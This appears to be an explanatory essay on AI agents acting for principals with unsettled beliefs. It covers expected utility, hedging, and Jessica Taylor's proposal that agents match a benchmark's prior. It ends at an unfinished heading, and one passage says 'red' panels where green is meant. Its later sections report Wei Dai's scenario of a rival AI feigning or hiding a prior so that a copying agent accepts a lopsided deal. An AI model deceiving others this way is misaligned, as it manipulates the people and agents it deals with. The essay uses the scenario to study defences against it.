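# How an AI agent should act when its principal has not settled what to believe

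## The problem of acting for someone who has not made up their mind

An AI agent is a program that answers questions and also takes actions for someone, such as buying, booking or trading. Many of these actions depend on facts that nobody knows yet, and the person the agent works for often has no settled opinion about them. The agent must then either commit that person's money, time or influence based on somebody's guess, or find a way to avoid relying on one.

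Suppose a client gives a trading agent $10,000 three weeks before an election and asks it to make the money grow. One fund holds companies that will do well if the incumbent wins, and another holds companies that will do well if the challenger wins. The client has no view on who will win and rarely answers messages, but the agent has to invest the money before the vote.

Brokerages already offer agents of this kind to the public. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that in late September the brokerage Robinhood opened agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models to all of its roughly 29 million customers. A customer gives instructions in plain English, can cap the size of trades, and can choose whether the agent must seek approval before each one. A competing broker, Interactive Brokers, lets eligible clients drop trade-by-trade approval inside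 a separate part of the account, provided the AI keeps to criteria the client has written. One of the company's sample instructions is to trim any holding above 10% of the portfolio back to 8% each morning. That instruction specifies what to do when a holding exceeds a limit, but not how likely the client thinks a given election result is.

The client here is the principal. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software does not agree to anything, so the definition fits a program imperfectly. Here, a principal is the person or group on whose behalf the agent acts. The American Law Institute also ties an agent's authority to what the agent reasonably believes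 the principal wishes, given what the principal has communicated, and this part of the law applies well to programs. The client has communicated a wish for more money but nothing about the election, and that wish alone does not determine which fund to choose.

### Expected utility and the missing number

The orthodox rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. A utility is a number that represents how much someone values an outcome, and an option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Staying dry with free hands has utility 10, staying dry with the umbrella has utility 5, and getting wet has utility 0. If the chance of rain is 0.6, taking the umbrella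 has an expected utility of 5, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

Without the 0.6, taking the umbrella is still worth 5, but leaving it is worth 10 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the unknown chance of rain. That is more than 5 if *p* is below one half and less than 5 if *p* is above it. The walker knows exactly what she wants, but the rule still cannot rank the two acts. It could do so only if one act were at least as good as the other in both kinds of weather, but taking the umbrella is better if it rains and leaving it is better if it stays dry.

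The election has the same structure. Suppose each fund turns $10,000 into $12,000 if its candidate wins and into $9,000 if its candidate loses. If we treat dollars as utilities for simplicity and write *p* for the probability that the incumbent wins, the incumbent's fund is worth 9,000 + 3,000*p* and the challenger's fund is worth 12,000 − 3,000*p*. At *p* = 0.7, the incumbent's fund is worth $11,100 and the challenger's $9,900. At *p* = 0.3, these values are reversed. In either case, an agent that buys the wrong fund costs the client $1,200 in expectation, calculated with the client's own probability.

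A person who has a *p* gets it from evidence and from a prior, meaning the probabilities they assign before seeing that evidence. Two people with the same evidence can therefore reach different answers. Suppose one investor starts out giving the incumbent a 1/2 chance and another starts at 1/5, and both see a poll that is twice as likely to appear if the incumbent is going to win as if the incumbent is going to lose. If both update correctly, the first moves to 2/3 and the second to 1/3, so they should buy different funds.

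The kind of uncertainty the agent faces also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls a prospect risky if the probabilities of its outcomes are known, and ambiguous if they are unknown or only partly known. For example, a bet on a fair roulette wheel is risky, while a bet on an election is ambiguous for most people.

Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard demonstration that people treat known and unknown probabilities differently in 1961. An urn holds ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or yellow in some unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". For someone maximising expected utility, the first choice makes sense only if red is more probable than blue, and the second only if blue is more probable than red,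 since yellow is in both bets. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, so an agent could not infer one by watching such a person bet.

How much this pattern shows is debatable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it robust in many experiments but cites others that found it less common than its reputation suggests. It also reports a rival explanation from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who think people apply a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet probably has an advantage. If so, the bettor could have definite probabilities and still distrust the urn's owner.

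### Three ways a belief can be unsettled

A belief is unsettled when the principal assigns no definite probability to a factual claim, or assigns one that the agent cannot find out. This definition covers three different situations.

The client may not have thought about the election, and so may be undecided between the two funds without thinking them equally good. A $20 rebate on one fund would decide the matter for an indifferent client, but an undecided client could welcome the rebate and remain just as undecided. Thinking about the question might help, but Weirich argues in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that an imprecise probability can stay imprecise through any amount of reflection if no new information arrives.

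Or the client may have a belief that the agent cannot find out. Perhaps she is on a flight, or she answers "pretty likely", or she states a number that her own bets contradict. An elicited belief is a probability obtained by asking the client or inferring it from her choices, and it can differ from what she actually believes. The philosopher Isaac Levi insisted on distinguishing a badly elicited belief from one that is truly indeterminate. The agent can be wrong about the client's belief only if she has one. But the distinction is hard for the agent to apply, because a client who has not shared her number looks the same from the outside as a client who has none.

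The principal may also be a group. Suppose the two investors with different priors form an investment club. Each has a settled opinion and will report it honestly, but the club has no probability of its own. Averaging their 2/3 and 1/3 gives 1/2, which neither of them believes and at which the two funds happen to tie. The agent could break the tie by giving one member's opinion more weight, but it would then be choosing between the members itself.

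Some economists would doubt that a person can be undecided in any sense that matters, since everyone eventually has to choose and the choice shows what they prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes that if preferences are only dispositions to choose, a person automatically has one between any two options. It adds that the demand for complete preferences is more persuasive when the options are much alike, and its example is investment portfolios, so the argument has some force here. But the two funds differ only in how the election affects them, and the same entry reports the view of Joyce and of Bradley that evidence can be too thin to commit a rational person to any exact probability. Delegation weakens the economists' argument further, because a choice made by the agent doesn't show what the client prefers.

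### Why power comes into it

The client's aims may be as unsettled as her beliefs. In five years she might want a house, an early retirement or a career in politics, but she can't yet say which. The agent can still do something useful, because money helps with all of them. Writers on AI call gathering such resources a convergent instrumental subgoal, an intermediate goal that serves a very wide range of final goals. The post *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf* starts from this idea. An AI that pursues such subgoals well for someone leaves that person with more power, and the person can decide later how to use it. The post treats the long-term balance of power between humans and AI systems as most of the problem of making AI safe.

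Philosophers disagree about how widely the idea applies. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* disputes Nick Bostrom's well-known version, which underlies arguments that advanced AI would seek power for itself. Those arguments depend on a claim about agents with almost any imaginable goals. The trading agent needs to assume only that a human client will nearly always have a use for money. This claim is much weaker, and most doubts about the stronger one don't apply to it.

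As the post notes, power is not a single quantity. A dollar that arrives if the incumbent wins and a dollar that arrives if the challenger wins are different goods, and nobody can add them together without a probability, which the principal lacks. The post therefore measures relative power separately for each way the fact could turn out, as the principal's share of the resources or influence that everyone holds in that case.

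Suppose investors together hold $1 million, with 60% in the incumbent's fund and 40% in the challenger's. Their total grows to $1.08 million if the incumbent wins and to $1.02 million if the challenger does. The client's $10,000 is 1% of the starting total and too small to shift it noticeably.

| Where the client's $10,000 goes | If the incumbent wins | If the challenger wins |
|---|---|---|
| All in the incumbent's fund | $12,000 (1.11% of the total) | $9,000 (0.88%) |
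| All in the challenger's fund | $9,000 (0.83%) | $12,000 (1.18%) |
| Half in each | $10,500 (0.97%) | $10,500 (1.03%) |
| 60% incumbent's, 40% challenger's | $10,800 (1.00%) | $10,200 (1.00%) |

An even split fixes the number of dollars but lets the client's share vary with the vote. The 60/40 split does the reverse. Which split is safer depends on what the money is for. Someone saving for groceries should care about dollars, while someone who will bid against the other investors for the same few houses has reason to care about the share.

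### Three policies

The agent can read the polls, form its own probability estimate and buy accordingly. This always produces an answer, and an agent that has read every poll may well forecast better than its client. But the client's savings then depend on a belief the client has never held. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, from the body that regulates American brokerages, lists the risk that AI agents may exceed the authority a user gave or meant to give. A further worry is that many agents could trade the same way at once. Roberts imagines trading agents conferring and then moving together into or out of an asset. If thousands of clients use the same model and it trades on its own estimate, this could happen without any conferring.

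The agent can instead elicit the client's belief, by asking directly or by some less intrusive method, and follow it. This leaves the decision with the person whose money is at stake. The case for such deference is best developed for the related question of whose attitude to risk should govern a choice made for someone else. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) gives the example of a patient who must either lose two years of life for certain or accept a 10% chance of losing eighteen. The gamble's expected loss is smaller (1.8 years), but a reasonable patient could refuse it. The paper identifies two main arguments for a proxy to follow the patient's attitude to risk: that this attitude helps determine what is in her interest, and that overriding it fails to respect her autonomy.

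The paper assumes, however, that patient and proxy agree on the probabilities. If they might disagree, the argument from interest is much weaker. Unlike an attitude to risk, a belief about an election can be false, and a client with inaccurate odds does not grow richer when the agent acts on them. The argument from autonomy holds up better, since people ordinarily have the right to invest on their own mistaken opinions, but it applies only when the client has an opinion. A client who has none will often make up a number if pressed, and the agent may then treat that number as a conviction.

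*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* discusses Lara Buchak's view that a proxy who doesn't know the other person's attitude to risk should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable, because nobody could reasonably complain of it. This advice does not apply straightforwardly to beliefs, since a probability of 0.3 for the incumbent is no more cautious than a probability of 0.7. Any caution has to come from how the agent divides the money.

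That is the idea behind hedging, in which the agent arranges the client's resources so that she is no worse off than her rivals whichever way the fact turns out. The 60/40 row of the table is an example. *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf* proposes hedging for users whose beliefs are unformed or hard to elicit, using solar panels rather than funds as its example. Hedging is attractive because the agent needs no probability for the election, though it does need to know how everyone else has invested. It also lowers the client's expected return if she did have a view after all. If she had thought the incumbent 70% likely to win, the 60/40 split would be worth $10,620 to her in expectation, $480 less than the fund she would have chosen.

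## Solar panels for a sun of unknown colour

This form of hedging comes from Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the long-term safety of AI. She uses the solar panels to argue for the claim in the title of her post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*. GreaterWrong (2016), a mirror of the discussion site LessWrong, lists the post under 30 December 2016, and MIRI (2017) included it in a February newsletter among new work on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum.

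Taylor supposes that in ten years the sun will turn either green or blue, and nobody knows which. People disagree about it, and they can't argue their way to agreement because they started from different priors. Some solar panels ("green panels") absorb green light and others ("blue panels") absorb blue. For simplicity, we assume that a panel produces nothing under the wrong sun. People buy more of the panels that suit the sun they expect.

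The example is useful because it is strange. No sun has ever changed colour like this, so the agent has no record to consult and no expert to defer to. An agent investing before an election, by contrast, can consult polls and check how accurate past polls were.

### One quantity of power for each world

Suppose Ann owns ten green panels and Ben owns ten blue ones. Under a green sun Ann has plenty of electricity and Ben has none, and under a blue sun the reverse is true. As with the election funds, nobody can say which of them is more powerful today without saying how likely a green sun is.

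Taylor therefore measures power with at least two numbers, one for each colour of sun. A person with six green panels and four blue ones still has more power than a person with five green and three blue, because she is ahead under either sun. Ann and Ben are each ahead under only one sun, so neither has more power overall.

Market prices are one way to supply the missing number. If green panels sell for $120 and blue ones for $80, Ann's panels are worth $1,200 and Ben's $800, and Ann can exchange hers for blue ones. These values are a reasonable measure of what each of them can buy while the market is open. But the prices depend partly on what other buyers expect, so an agent that measures its user's power this way is relying on those buyers' beliefs about the sun. Once the sun has changed, one kind of panel will be worthless, whatever its earlier price.

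Every further question that affects the panels multiplies the number of worlds. If the new sun might also be brighter or dimmer, there are four worlds and so four amounts of power. Ten yes-or-no questions would make 1,024 worlds.

### Two rules for buying panels

Taylor proposes that the AI should gain the kind of power its principal cares about, so if the principal thinks the sun will turn green, it should buy green panels. If the principal hasn't decided, or the AI has trouble finding out what the principal believes, it should follow what she calls a conservative strategy and make sure that the principal loses no power whichever colour the sun turns. It does this by matching the mix of panels that everybody is buying. If 60% of all panels absorb green light, it spends 60% of the principal's panel budget on green panels and 40% on blue ones.

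This is matching, which means dividing the user's resources among the possible worlds in the same proportions as a benchmark agent does. The benchmark agent is the rival or group of rivals that the user must not fall behind, in this case everyone else who buys panels.

To see what matching achieves, suppose the others own 54 green panels and 36 blue ones, and the user can afford 10 panels of either colour. If she buys 6 green and 4 blue, she owns a tenth of the working panels under either sun, 6 of 60 if it is green and 4 of 40 if it is blue.

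| The user's ten panels | Her share of the energy if the sun turns green | Her share if it turns blue | Her expected share if green has probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 green | 15.6% | 0% | 9.38% |
| 6 green, 4 blue | 10% | 10% | 10.00% |
| 5 green, 5 blue | 8.5% | 12.2% | 9.96% |
| 10 blue | 0% | 21.7% | 8.70% |

With matching, the user buys a tenth of the panels and gets a tenth of the energy under either sun. No other division guarantees her as much. If she swapped one more blue panel for a green one, she would get 11.5% of the energy under a green sun but only 7.7% under a blue one.

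The even split is a bet on blue, although it looks more neutral than 6 and 4. The others have bought fewer blue panels than red, so each blue panel gives the user a larger share of the energy under a blue sun than each red panel does under a red one.

Taylor concedes that matching is worse than what the AI could do for a user with more definite beliefs. A user who was correctly sure that the sun was green would get 15.6% of the energy instead of 10%. She defends matching on the grounds that it leaves the undecided user no worse off than before.

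### The belief behind the 60/40 split

The last column of the table suggests that matching is also the best choice for a user who wants the largest expected share and gives green a probability of 0.6. A little calculus confirms it. If she buys *g* green panels and 10 − *g* blue ones, her expected share is

0.6 × *g*/(54 + *g*) + 0.4 × (10 − *g*)/(46 − *g*).

The first fraction is her share under a green sun and the second is her share under a blue one. Buying more green panels increases the first term at a rate of 0.6 × 54/(54 + *g*)² and, because they replace blue panels, reduces the second at a rate of 0.4 × 36/(46 − *g*)². At *g* = 6 these rates are 32.4/3,600 and 14.4/1,600, which both equal 0.009, so she gains nothing by moving a little money in either direction. As *g* rises, the first rate falls and the second rises, so 6 is the only peak. The same calculation shows that if a fraction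 *p* of the others' panels are green, matching is best for a user who gives green the probability *p*.

A user with a different probability should buy a different mix of panels. If she thinks the two colours equally likely, she should buy about 1 green panel and 9 blue ones. That gives her 1.8% of the energy under a green sun and 20% under a blue one, for an expected share of 10.9%. Even a user who gives green a 55% chance should buy 4 green panels and 6 blue ones, because the others have already put a larger share of their purchases into green than her odds justify. So Taylor's rule of buying for the colour the user expects is too simple if the user wants the largest expected share. The agent also has to compare the user's probability with the one implied by everyone else's purchases.

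An agent that matches therefore buys exactly what it would buy for a user who assigned probability 0.6 to a green sun. It still relies on a belief, but one taken from the benchmark rather than from the user.

The borrowed number does not have to be accurate, though. The user gets 10% of the energy under either sun, so her expected share is 10% whether the true chance of green is 0.6 or 0.01. But the agent does need to know the others' holdings accurately. If it mistakenly thought they were 70% green and bought 7 green panels and 3 blue ones, the user would again get 11.5% under a green sun or 7.7% under a blue one.

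Taylor thinks an AI can do without good priors about facts that are hard to verify, provided it can estimate the effective priors of the agents its user wants to keep up with. This could be much easier, because people can count solar panels now but would have to wait ten years to check a forecast of the sun's colour.

### Why the comparison is with a rival

Taylor asks her readers to begin with Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (Arbital was a website for explanatory writing). AI systems may serve some other values better than they serve ours, and Christiano describes the control problem as making that difference as small as possible. He sees a difficulty with this definition, because human values might be harder to satisfy than some others. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a simpler task than one whose goal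 is human flourishing, so it could do better on this measure even if both were equally capable.

Christiano proposes comparing AI systems only on convergent instrumental subgoals. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) traces this idea to Steve Omohundro's work on the "basic drives" of AI agents. A paperclip maximiser and a friend of humanity both want money, so we can ask which is better at getting it. Christiano thinks that closing the gap on these subgoals alone would be pretty good news for AI safety, because most catastrophic scenarios involve AI systems that fail to pursue them effectively for us.

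*Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), a set of slides with the same title as the essay, laid out the comparison with a benchmark a month after Taylor's post. The benchmark is some AI system that works, and the designer tries to build an "aligned analog" that is nearly as efficient and stays so as the underlying technology improves. Each possible benchmark poses a different problem. If the designer fails, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned AI grows in influence.

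The panels illustrate one way an aligned AI can fall behind a benchmark AI that is no more capable. Suppose the benchmark AI invests 60/40 in favour of panels for a green sun, while the aligned AI, having no idea what colour the sun will be, invests half and half. If the sun turns green, the aligned AI loses ground. Taylor proposes estimating the benchmark's effective prior and building the aligned AI to use a similar one, which should make it competitive in all possible futures.

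### Estimating an effective prior

The word "effective" matters because purchases depend on what a buyer values as well as what she believes. Taylor treats expecting a green sun as equivalent to caring more about the futures in which the sun is green. A buyer might think the two colours equally likely but value energy one and a half times as much in a green world. She then weights the worlds 0.75 to 0.5, or 60 to 40, so she buys the same panels as someone who gives green a probability of 0.6 and values energy equally in both worlds.

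New evidence doesn't separate them either. If both see a sign that is twice as likely before a blue sun as before a green one, both lower their weight on green to 43%. An agent that only aims to match them can ignore the difference between what they believe and what they care about.

The 60/40 figure may not match any single buyer's beliefs. Fifty-four people who are certain of a green sun and thirty-six who are certain of a blue one could produce it by buying one panel each. For dealing with several rival AIs that hold different beliefs, Christiano suggested averaging the beliefs, weighted by each rival's current influence, and revising the weights as their influence changes. For example, if an AI with two thirds of the influence gives green a probability of 0.75 and another with one third gives it 0.3, the user's agent should act on 0.6. If the two later become equally influential, it should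 move to 0.525.

An agent that knows what a rival has done may still be unable to match its results. Taylor raises this problem in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, a follow-up about coalitions that copy their rivals. The best way to gain resources depends on the agent's situation, such as where it is. If the rival's panels stand in a desert and the user's roof is on a cloudy coast, buying the same panels won't produce the same share of the energy. The agent would have to copy the rival's method of choosing a plan to suit its circumstances, and Taylor says it is not obvious how to infer that method from the rival's behaviour.

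She also applies matching to some matters of preference. A discount rate measures how much less someone values a benefit for each year of delay, and Taylor compares it to a prior about which times matter. Preferences about which parts of the universe are best to colonise are similarly a kind of prior about which locations matter. In each case the AI would estimate which types of power the benchmark will try to acquire, then acquire the same types for its user. If the benchmark put 70% of its money into assets that pay out within ten years and 30% into assets that pay out in a century, the user's AI would do the same.

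This extension is shakier than the original. The sun will turn either green or blue, but the next decade and the next century will both arrive, and what happens in one affects the other. A rival that gains a large lead in the next decade might use it to take the user's long-term assets. So, unlike her shares under different suns, the user's shares at different times are not independent. Matching the benchmark's investments at every date would avoid giving the benchmark such a lead at the start, but only if both also use their earnings equally well.

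### Christiano's interim solution

An agent that copies a rival's prior also copies the rival's mistakes. Christiano replied to Taylor's post that matching a rival's prior is only an interim solution. He expected AI systems to switch to a "correct" prior before they gained access to most of the universe's resources, perhaps within a thousand years. Until then, the point of matching is to avoid losing influence.

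This makes the downside of matching easier to accept. An undecided user cannot yet tell which departures from the benchmark would be improvements, but if she keeps her share, she will still have something to invest when she can. Suppose that in year five astronomers find a reliable way to predict the sun's colour, and they predict green. Blue panels lose their resale value. The user who matched still owns a tenth of the panels that have any value, while a user whose AI bought only blue panels has nothing left to trade.

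It is less clear what would make a prior correct. Taylor stipulated that the disagreement about the sun seems irreconcilable because it results from different priors. If so, better reasoning might never lead people to agree. Christiano put "correct" in quotation marks in his reply and did not define it. He may have meant a prior that people would endorse after much longer reflection, in which case the interim lasts until they have finished reflecting.

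An interim policy is also easier to protect from a rival's honest mistakes than from deliberate ones. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, worried that a rival could choose its beliefs to exploit an agent that copies them.

### When keeping one's share is not enough

Matching requires resources that the agent can divide. If the user can afford only one panel, her AI must choose a colour. A green panel gives her 1.8% of the energy or nothing, and a blue panel gives her 2.7% or nothing. The AI could choose at random, with a 60% chance of picking green. She would then get about 1.1% on average under either sun, but she would still have no electricity if the AI picked the wrong colour. Ten such users could pool their money and buy 6 green panels and 4 blue ones. Someone deciding whether to emigrate can't split the choice this way, because she must either go or stay.

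Matching the others' mix of panels also works only if the user cares about her share of the energy rather than the amount. Suppose the others own 81 green panels and 9 blue ones, and she matches them with 9 green and 1 blue. If the sun turns blue, she still has a tenth of the energy, but it comes from a single panel. If her household needs four working panels to get through the winter, it will be cold. An even split would have given her five.

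Even a user who does care about her share of the energy may need that share to pass some threshold. Suppose anyone who produces 12% of the energy gets a seat on the board that runs the grid. In the original example, where other people own 54 green panels and 36 blue ones, matching never gets the user a seat, but an even split gets her one if the sun turns blue.

Matching can also fail in a third way, if a disaster destroys everyone's resources. Taylor expects humans' share of the resources in space to end up close to their share of power when space colonisation begins, but only if no disaster, such as a severe nuclear winter, has left both humans and AIs permanently unable to colonise space. A measure of relative power would not show such losses because they fall on everyone at once.

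Suppose there is also a 40% chance that the sun goes dark and no panel works. A device that costs as much as two panels would halve this risk for everyone. If the user's AI buys the device, she can afford only 8 panels, and her share under a green or blue sun falls from 10% to 8.2%. But the chance that the sun stays lit rises from 60% to 80%, so her expected share, counting a dark sun as zero, rises from 6% to 6.5%. An AI that copied a benchmark that doesn't include the device would not buy it. The AI needs a probability for the dark sun to see that the device is worth its price, and matching a benchmark can't provide one.

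People disagree about how much this matters in the long run. In the discussion under *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, one participant argued that people who care mainly about the far future are competing for a mostly fixed total of resources, apart from rare events such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would destroy everything it reached. Another replied that space colonisation looks more like a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone takes too much of a shared resource and ruins it, and cited Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons*.

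The same reply pointed out that the threat of war can change the balance of power even if no war happens. One side can threaten mutual destruction, a strategy that a more altruistic side cannot copy. In the solar-panel example, a rival might threaten to smash every panel on Earth unless the user handed over half of hers. Even if her AI had matched the rival's purchases perfectly, it could not credibly make the same threat, because she would rather lose five panels than see everyone lose all of them.

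## A rival that chooses its beliefs to exploit the copier

An agent that borrows a rival's beliefs depends on how the rival got them. In the comments under *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, Wei Dai asked what Taylor's agent would do if the rival held a foolish belief, and then what if the rival had chosen that belief on purpose. Taylor and Christiano could answer some of this, but by the end Taylor was unsure how to choose the agent that the user's AI should copy.

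### Copying a rival that wastes its money

Dai's foolish rival is convinced that P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly, as with a sudoku. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. If they were the same, fast methods would exist in principle for breaking most codes and for solving many planning problems that now take far too long.

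The rival puts all its resources into looking for such a method. The user has no opinion about P and NP, so her agent adopts the rival's prior and puts her resources into the same search, which will probably fail.

Taylor replied that this seems fine as long as both spend the same percentage. The agent could have gained more power in expectation by not searching, but the user has lost no relative power. Suppose the user and the rival start with $100 each, and each spends $90 and finds nothing. The user still has half of their combined money. Taylor also noted, following Christiano, that people might correct the borrowed prior later.

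This reply can fail when there is a third party. If another investor also has $100 and ignores the search, the user falls from a third of the money to $10 of the remaining $120, or 8.3%. The user's agent could have prevented this by matching the combined spending rate of the other two investors. They spent $90 of their $200, or 45%, so the agent would have spent $45 and kept $55 of the remaining $165, which is still a third. Taylor's reply therefore holds if the benchmark includes everyone who competes with the user for the same things. Taylor's rule for solar panels meets this condition because it copies the mix that everybody buys. But she also proposes building an aligned AI to keep up with one particular unaligned AI, and in that case any third party gains relative to both when they both waste money.

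The reply also assumes that a successful search would pay the searchers in proportion to what they spent. Solar panels do pay in proportion to spending, but a search can have a single winner. If the first to find the method keeps it secret and uses it to take everything, two equal searchers each have an even chance of winning. The user's expected share is still half, but she can no longer count on getting half if P equals NP. If the winner would instead publish the method, her agent should save her money and let the rival pay for the search.

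### Averaging the beliefs of several rivals

Dai also asked what the agent should do about several unaligned AIs with different priors, since power will shift among them as some turn out to be right and others wrong. Christiano's influence-weighted average was his answer to this question. If one rival with 60% of the influence gives a green sun a probability of 0.9 and another with 40% gives it 0.2, the agent acts on a probability of 0.62. If the influence shifts to 75% and 25%, the agent acts on 0.725. Wealth-weighted prices in a betting market move similarly.

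At any one moment, this average is coherent, since its probabilities of 0.62 for green and 0.38 for blue add up to 1. But if the larger rival gained its extra influence by winning a patent lawsuit, the agent has become more confident that the sun is green although nobody has learned anything about the sun.

Christiano acknowledged that averaging might produce beliefs that are open to a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that an agent accepts as fair but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the sun turns green. The agent considers $62 a fair price when its probability is 0.62, and $72.50 when its probability is 0.725. A trader who knows how the lawsuit will end can buy a ticket from the agent for $62 and sell it back for $72.50 after the verdict. The agent's user then loses $10.50 whether or not the sun turns green. If the trader knew that the rival would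 lose influence instead, he could sell the agent a ticket before the verdict and buy it back for less afterward.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a loss shows that the agent is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* covers arguments about how beliefs should change over time and arguments about beliefs held at one time. Only an argument about change could show that this agent is irrational. Mahtani (2014), in *Dutch books, coherence, and logical consistency*, calls an agent incoherent only if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. On her account, the Dutch book argument fails for Reflection, roughly the principle that people's present beliefs should agree with the beliefs they expect to hold later. She leaves open whether a Dutch book argument succeeds for the standard rule for revising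 beliefs on new evidence. So the agent may not be irrational, even though it loses $10.50.

Christiano wasn't very worried about the problem, because an agent that notices a Dutch book can run it itself and do even better. He didn't spell out the trades. One possibility is to trade on the rivals' disagreement. The second rival should be willing to sell the ticket for $30 and the first should be willing to pay $80 for it, so an agent could buy from one, sell to the other and make $50 without any risk. But the rivals can also trade with each other, and once they do, most of that profit disappears. The other possibility is to foresee the shift in influence and buy tickets before it happens. The agent would need its own forecast of who will gain influence, which should be easier than forecasting the sun.

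This is a reasonable answer to accidental shifts. It is weaker when a rival causes the shift, because a rival that plans to merge with another or hand over its assets knows about the change before the agent does. The rival can trade with the agent before carrying out the plan.

### Believing something in order to be copied

In Dai's most damaging example, a rival looks for a statement S such that the agent can't ask its user how likely S is, and the rival would probably win a future war against the agent if S is true. S might be an obscure conjecture in physics that would make the rival's weapons more effective. The rival adopts a high prior for S, waits for the agent to copy it, and then offers a deal that greatly favours itself.

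Suppose the rival would win with probability 0.95 if S is true and 0.5 if S is false. If the agent gives S a probability of 0.01, it estimates its chance of losing at 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.50. After copying a prior of 0.9, it estimates that chance at 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905, even though the rival has built no new weapons.

Copying lets the rival get away with a much smaller offer. Suppose the winner of the war takes all 100 units of some resource and each side loses 5 units by fighting. Before copying, the agent expects about 44.6 units from a war, so it should refuse any settlement that gives its user less. After copying, it expects only 4.5 units and should accept an offer of 5.

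The trick works only if the agent copies the rival's belief. If the agent keeps its original probability of 0.01 for S while the rival sincerely assigns it 0.9, the rival expects 85.5 units from fighting and the agent expects 44.6. These add up to more than 100, so no division satisfies both and they fight. By the rival's old estimate, that war is worth only about 45.5 units to it, less than an even split. A rival that really changes its beliefs is therefore taking a risk, but one that only pretends to believe S can back down if the agent doesn't copy it.

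### Which agent to copy

Taylor first blamed the choice of benchmark. In her account, the original rival designs a successor with a weird prior, and then we try to design an agent to compete with the successor. This can't work, because the successor believes it will win, and an agent that copies it will believe so too. We should have designed our agent to compete with the original rival, which has its own beliefs and doesn't necessarily expect to win.

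Dai answered that the agent did start with the original rival's prior. When the rival hands its resources to the successor, the agent detects a shift in power and, if it follows Christiano's averaging rule, changes its prior to match. The rule meant to handle several rivals therefore lets the rival change the agent's beliefs whenever it likes.

Other rivals would reduce the effect. Suppose the schemer has 60% of the influence and a second rival has the other 40%. The second rival stays out of the conflict and gives S a probability of 0.01. After the handover, the average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.544.

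| Whose belief about S the agent uses | Probability of S | Estimated chance of losing | Smallest settlement it should accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original rival's | 0.01 | 0.50 | 44.6 units |
| The average of the successor's and the second rival's | 0.544 | 0.74 | 20.5 units |
| The successor's | 0.9 | 0.905 | 4.5 units |

Even with the second rival's influence, the agent would give up more than half of what it should have held out for.

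Dai asked whether the agent could tell different kinds of power shift apart, for instance by ignoring influence that one AI gives to another and counting only influence that an AI gains when its predictions come true. But he also pointed out that the original rival could easily hide its prior and pretend to have been the successor all along, so the agent would have no handover to detect.

Simpler forms of secrecy are already common. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of a hedge fund that can't copy a competitor because the competitor hides what it is doing. That fund knows it is missing something, whereas Dai's rival gives the agent a false belief to copy. Clifton describes the general obstacle in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*. A model of another agent is unidentifiable if several candidate models would produce the same observations.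 A rival that believes S and a rival that wants others to believe S could make the same announcements and purchases for years.

People also have more reason to deceive a wealthier user. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* points out that gaining resources can make a person's beliefs less accurate for this reason. An agent that protects its user's share for decades makes her a better target for deception.

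Taylor then proposed that the agent copy the original AI system as it was before it did things like hiding its prior. If that system already had weird beliefs, the designers should trace those beliefs to the process that produced the system. At the most general level, they could treat a whole programme of AI research, development and deployment as the agent to compete with, and try to build an aligned version of it. For example, if a company trains a rival by some method, the user's AI could be trained the same way with a different goal, and nobody would need to read the rival's prior.

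Taylor hoped that this would give the two systems "symmetric" weird beliefs. If the rival falsely thinks it owns a lot of resources, the user's AI should falsely think the same of itself. In the war, the user's AI would copy the rival's self-confidence and expect to win with probability 0.905. The rival could no longer talk it into a bad deal. But both sides would now expect 85.5 units from fighting, and no division of 100 units gives both of them that much. Clifton lists mistaken beliefs about one another as one way that agents might get into catastrophic conflict, and the designers would be introducing such a mistake deliberately.

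The principals might do better to settle some of this before they deploy anything. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, considers principals who all say that they will deploy agents aimed at an outcome each principal considers fair. Each agent would want to play its part if it believed the others were playing theirs. The principals would also have to agree on priors, or on a way of choosing them, and somebody would have to check that the agents had the agreed priors. But a principal who planned to cheat could hide a prior from an inspector as well as from a copier.

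Taylor called the high-level picture "pretty sketchy" and said she was not sure what to do about ongoing shifts in power. Her last proposal makes the attack harder, since the history of a research programme is harder to fake than a stated belief. But it also requires much more information than her original proposal, which relied on things anyone can count, such as solar panels. Few companies would show a competitor how they train their systems.

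### Beliefs an agent can safely borrow

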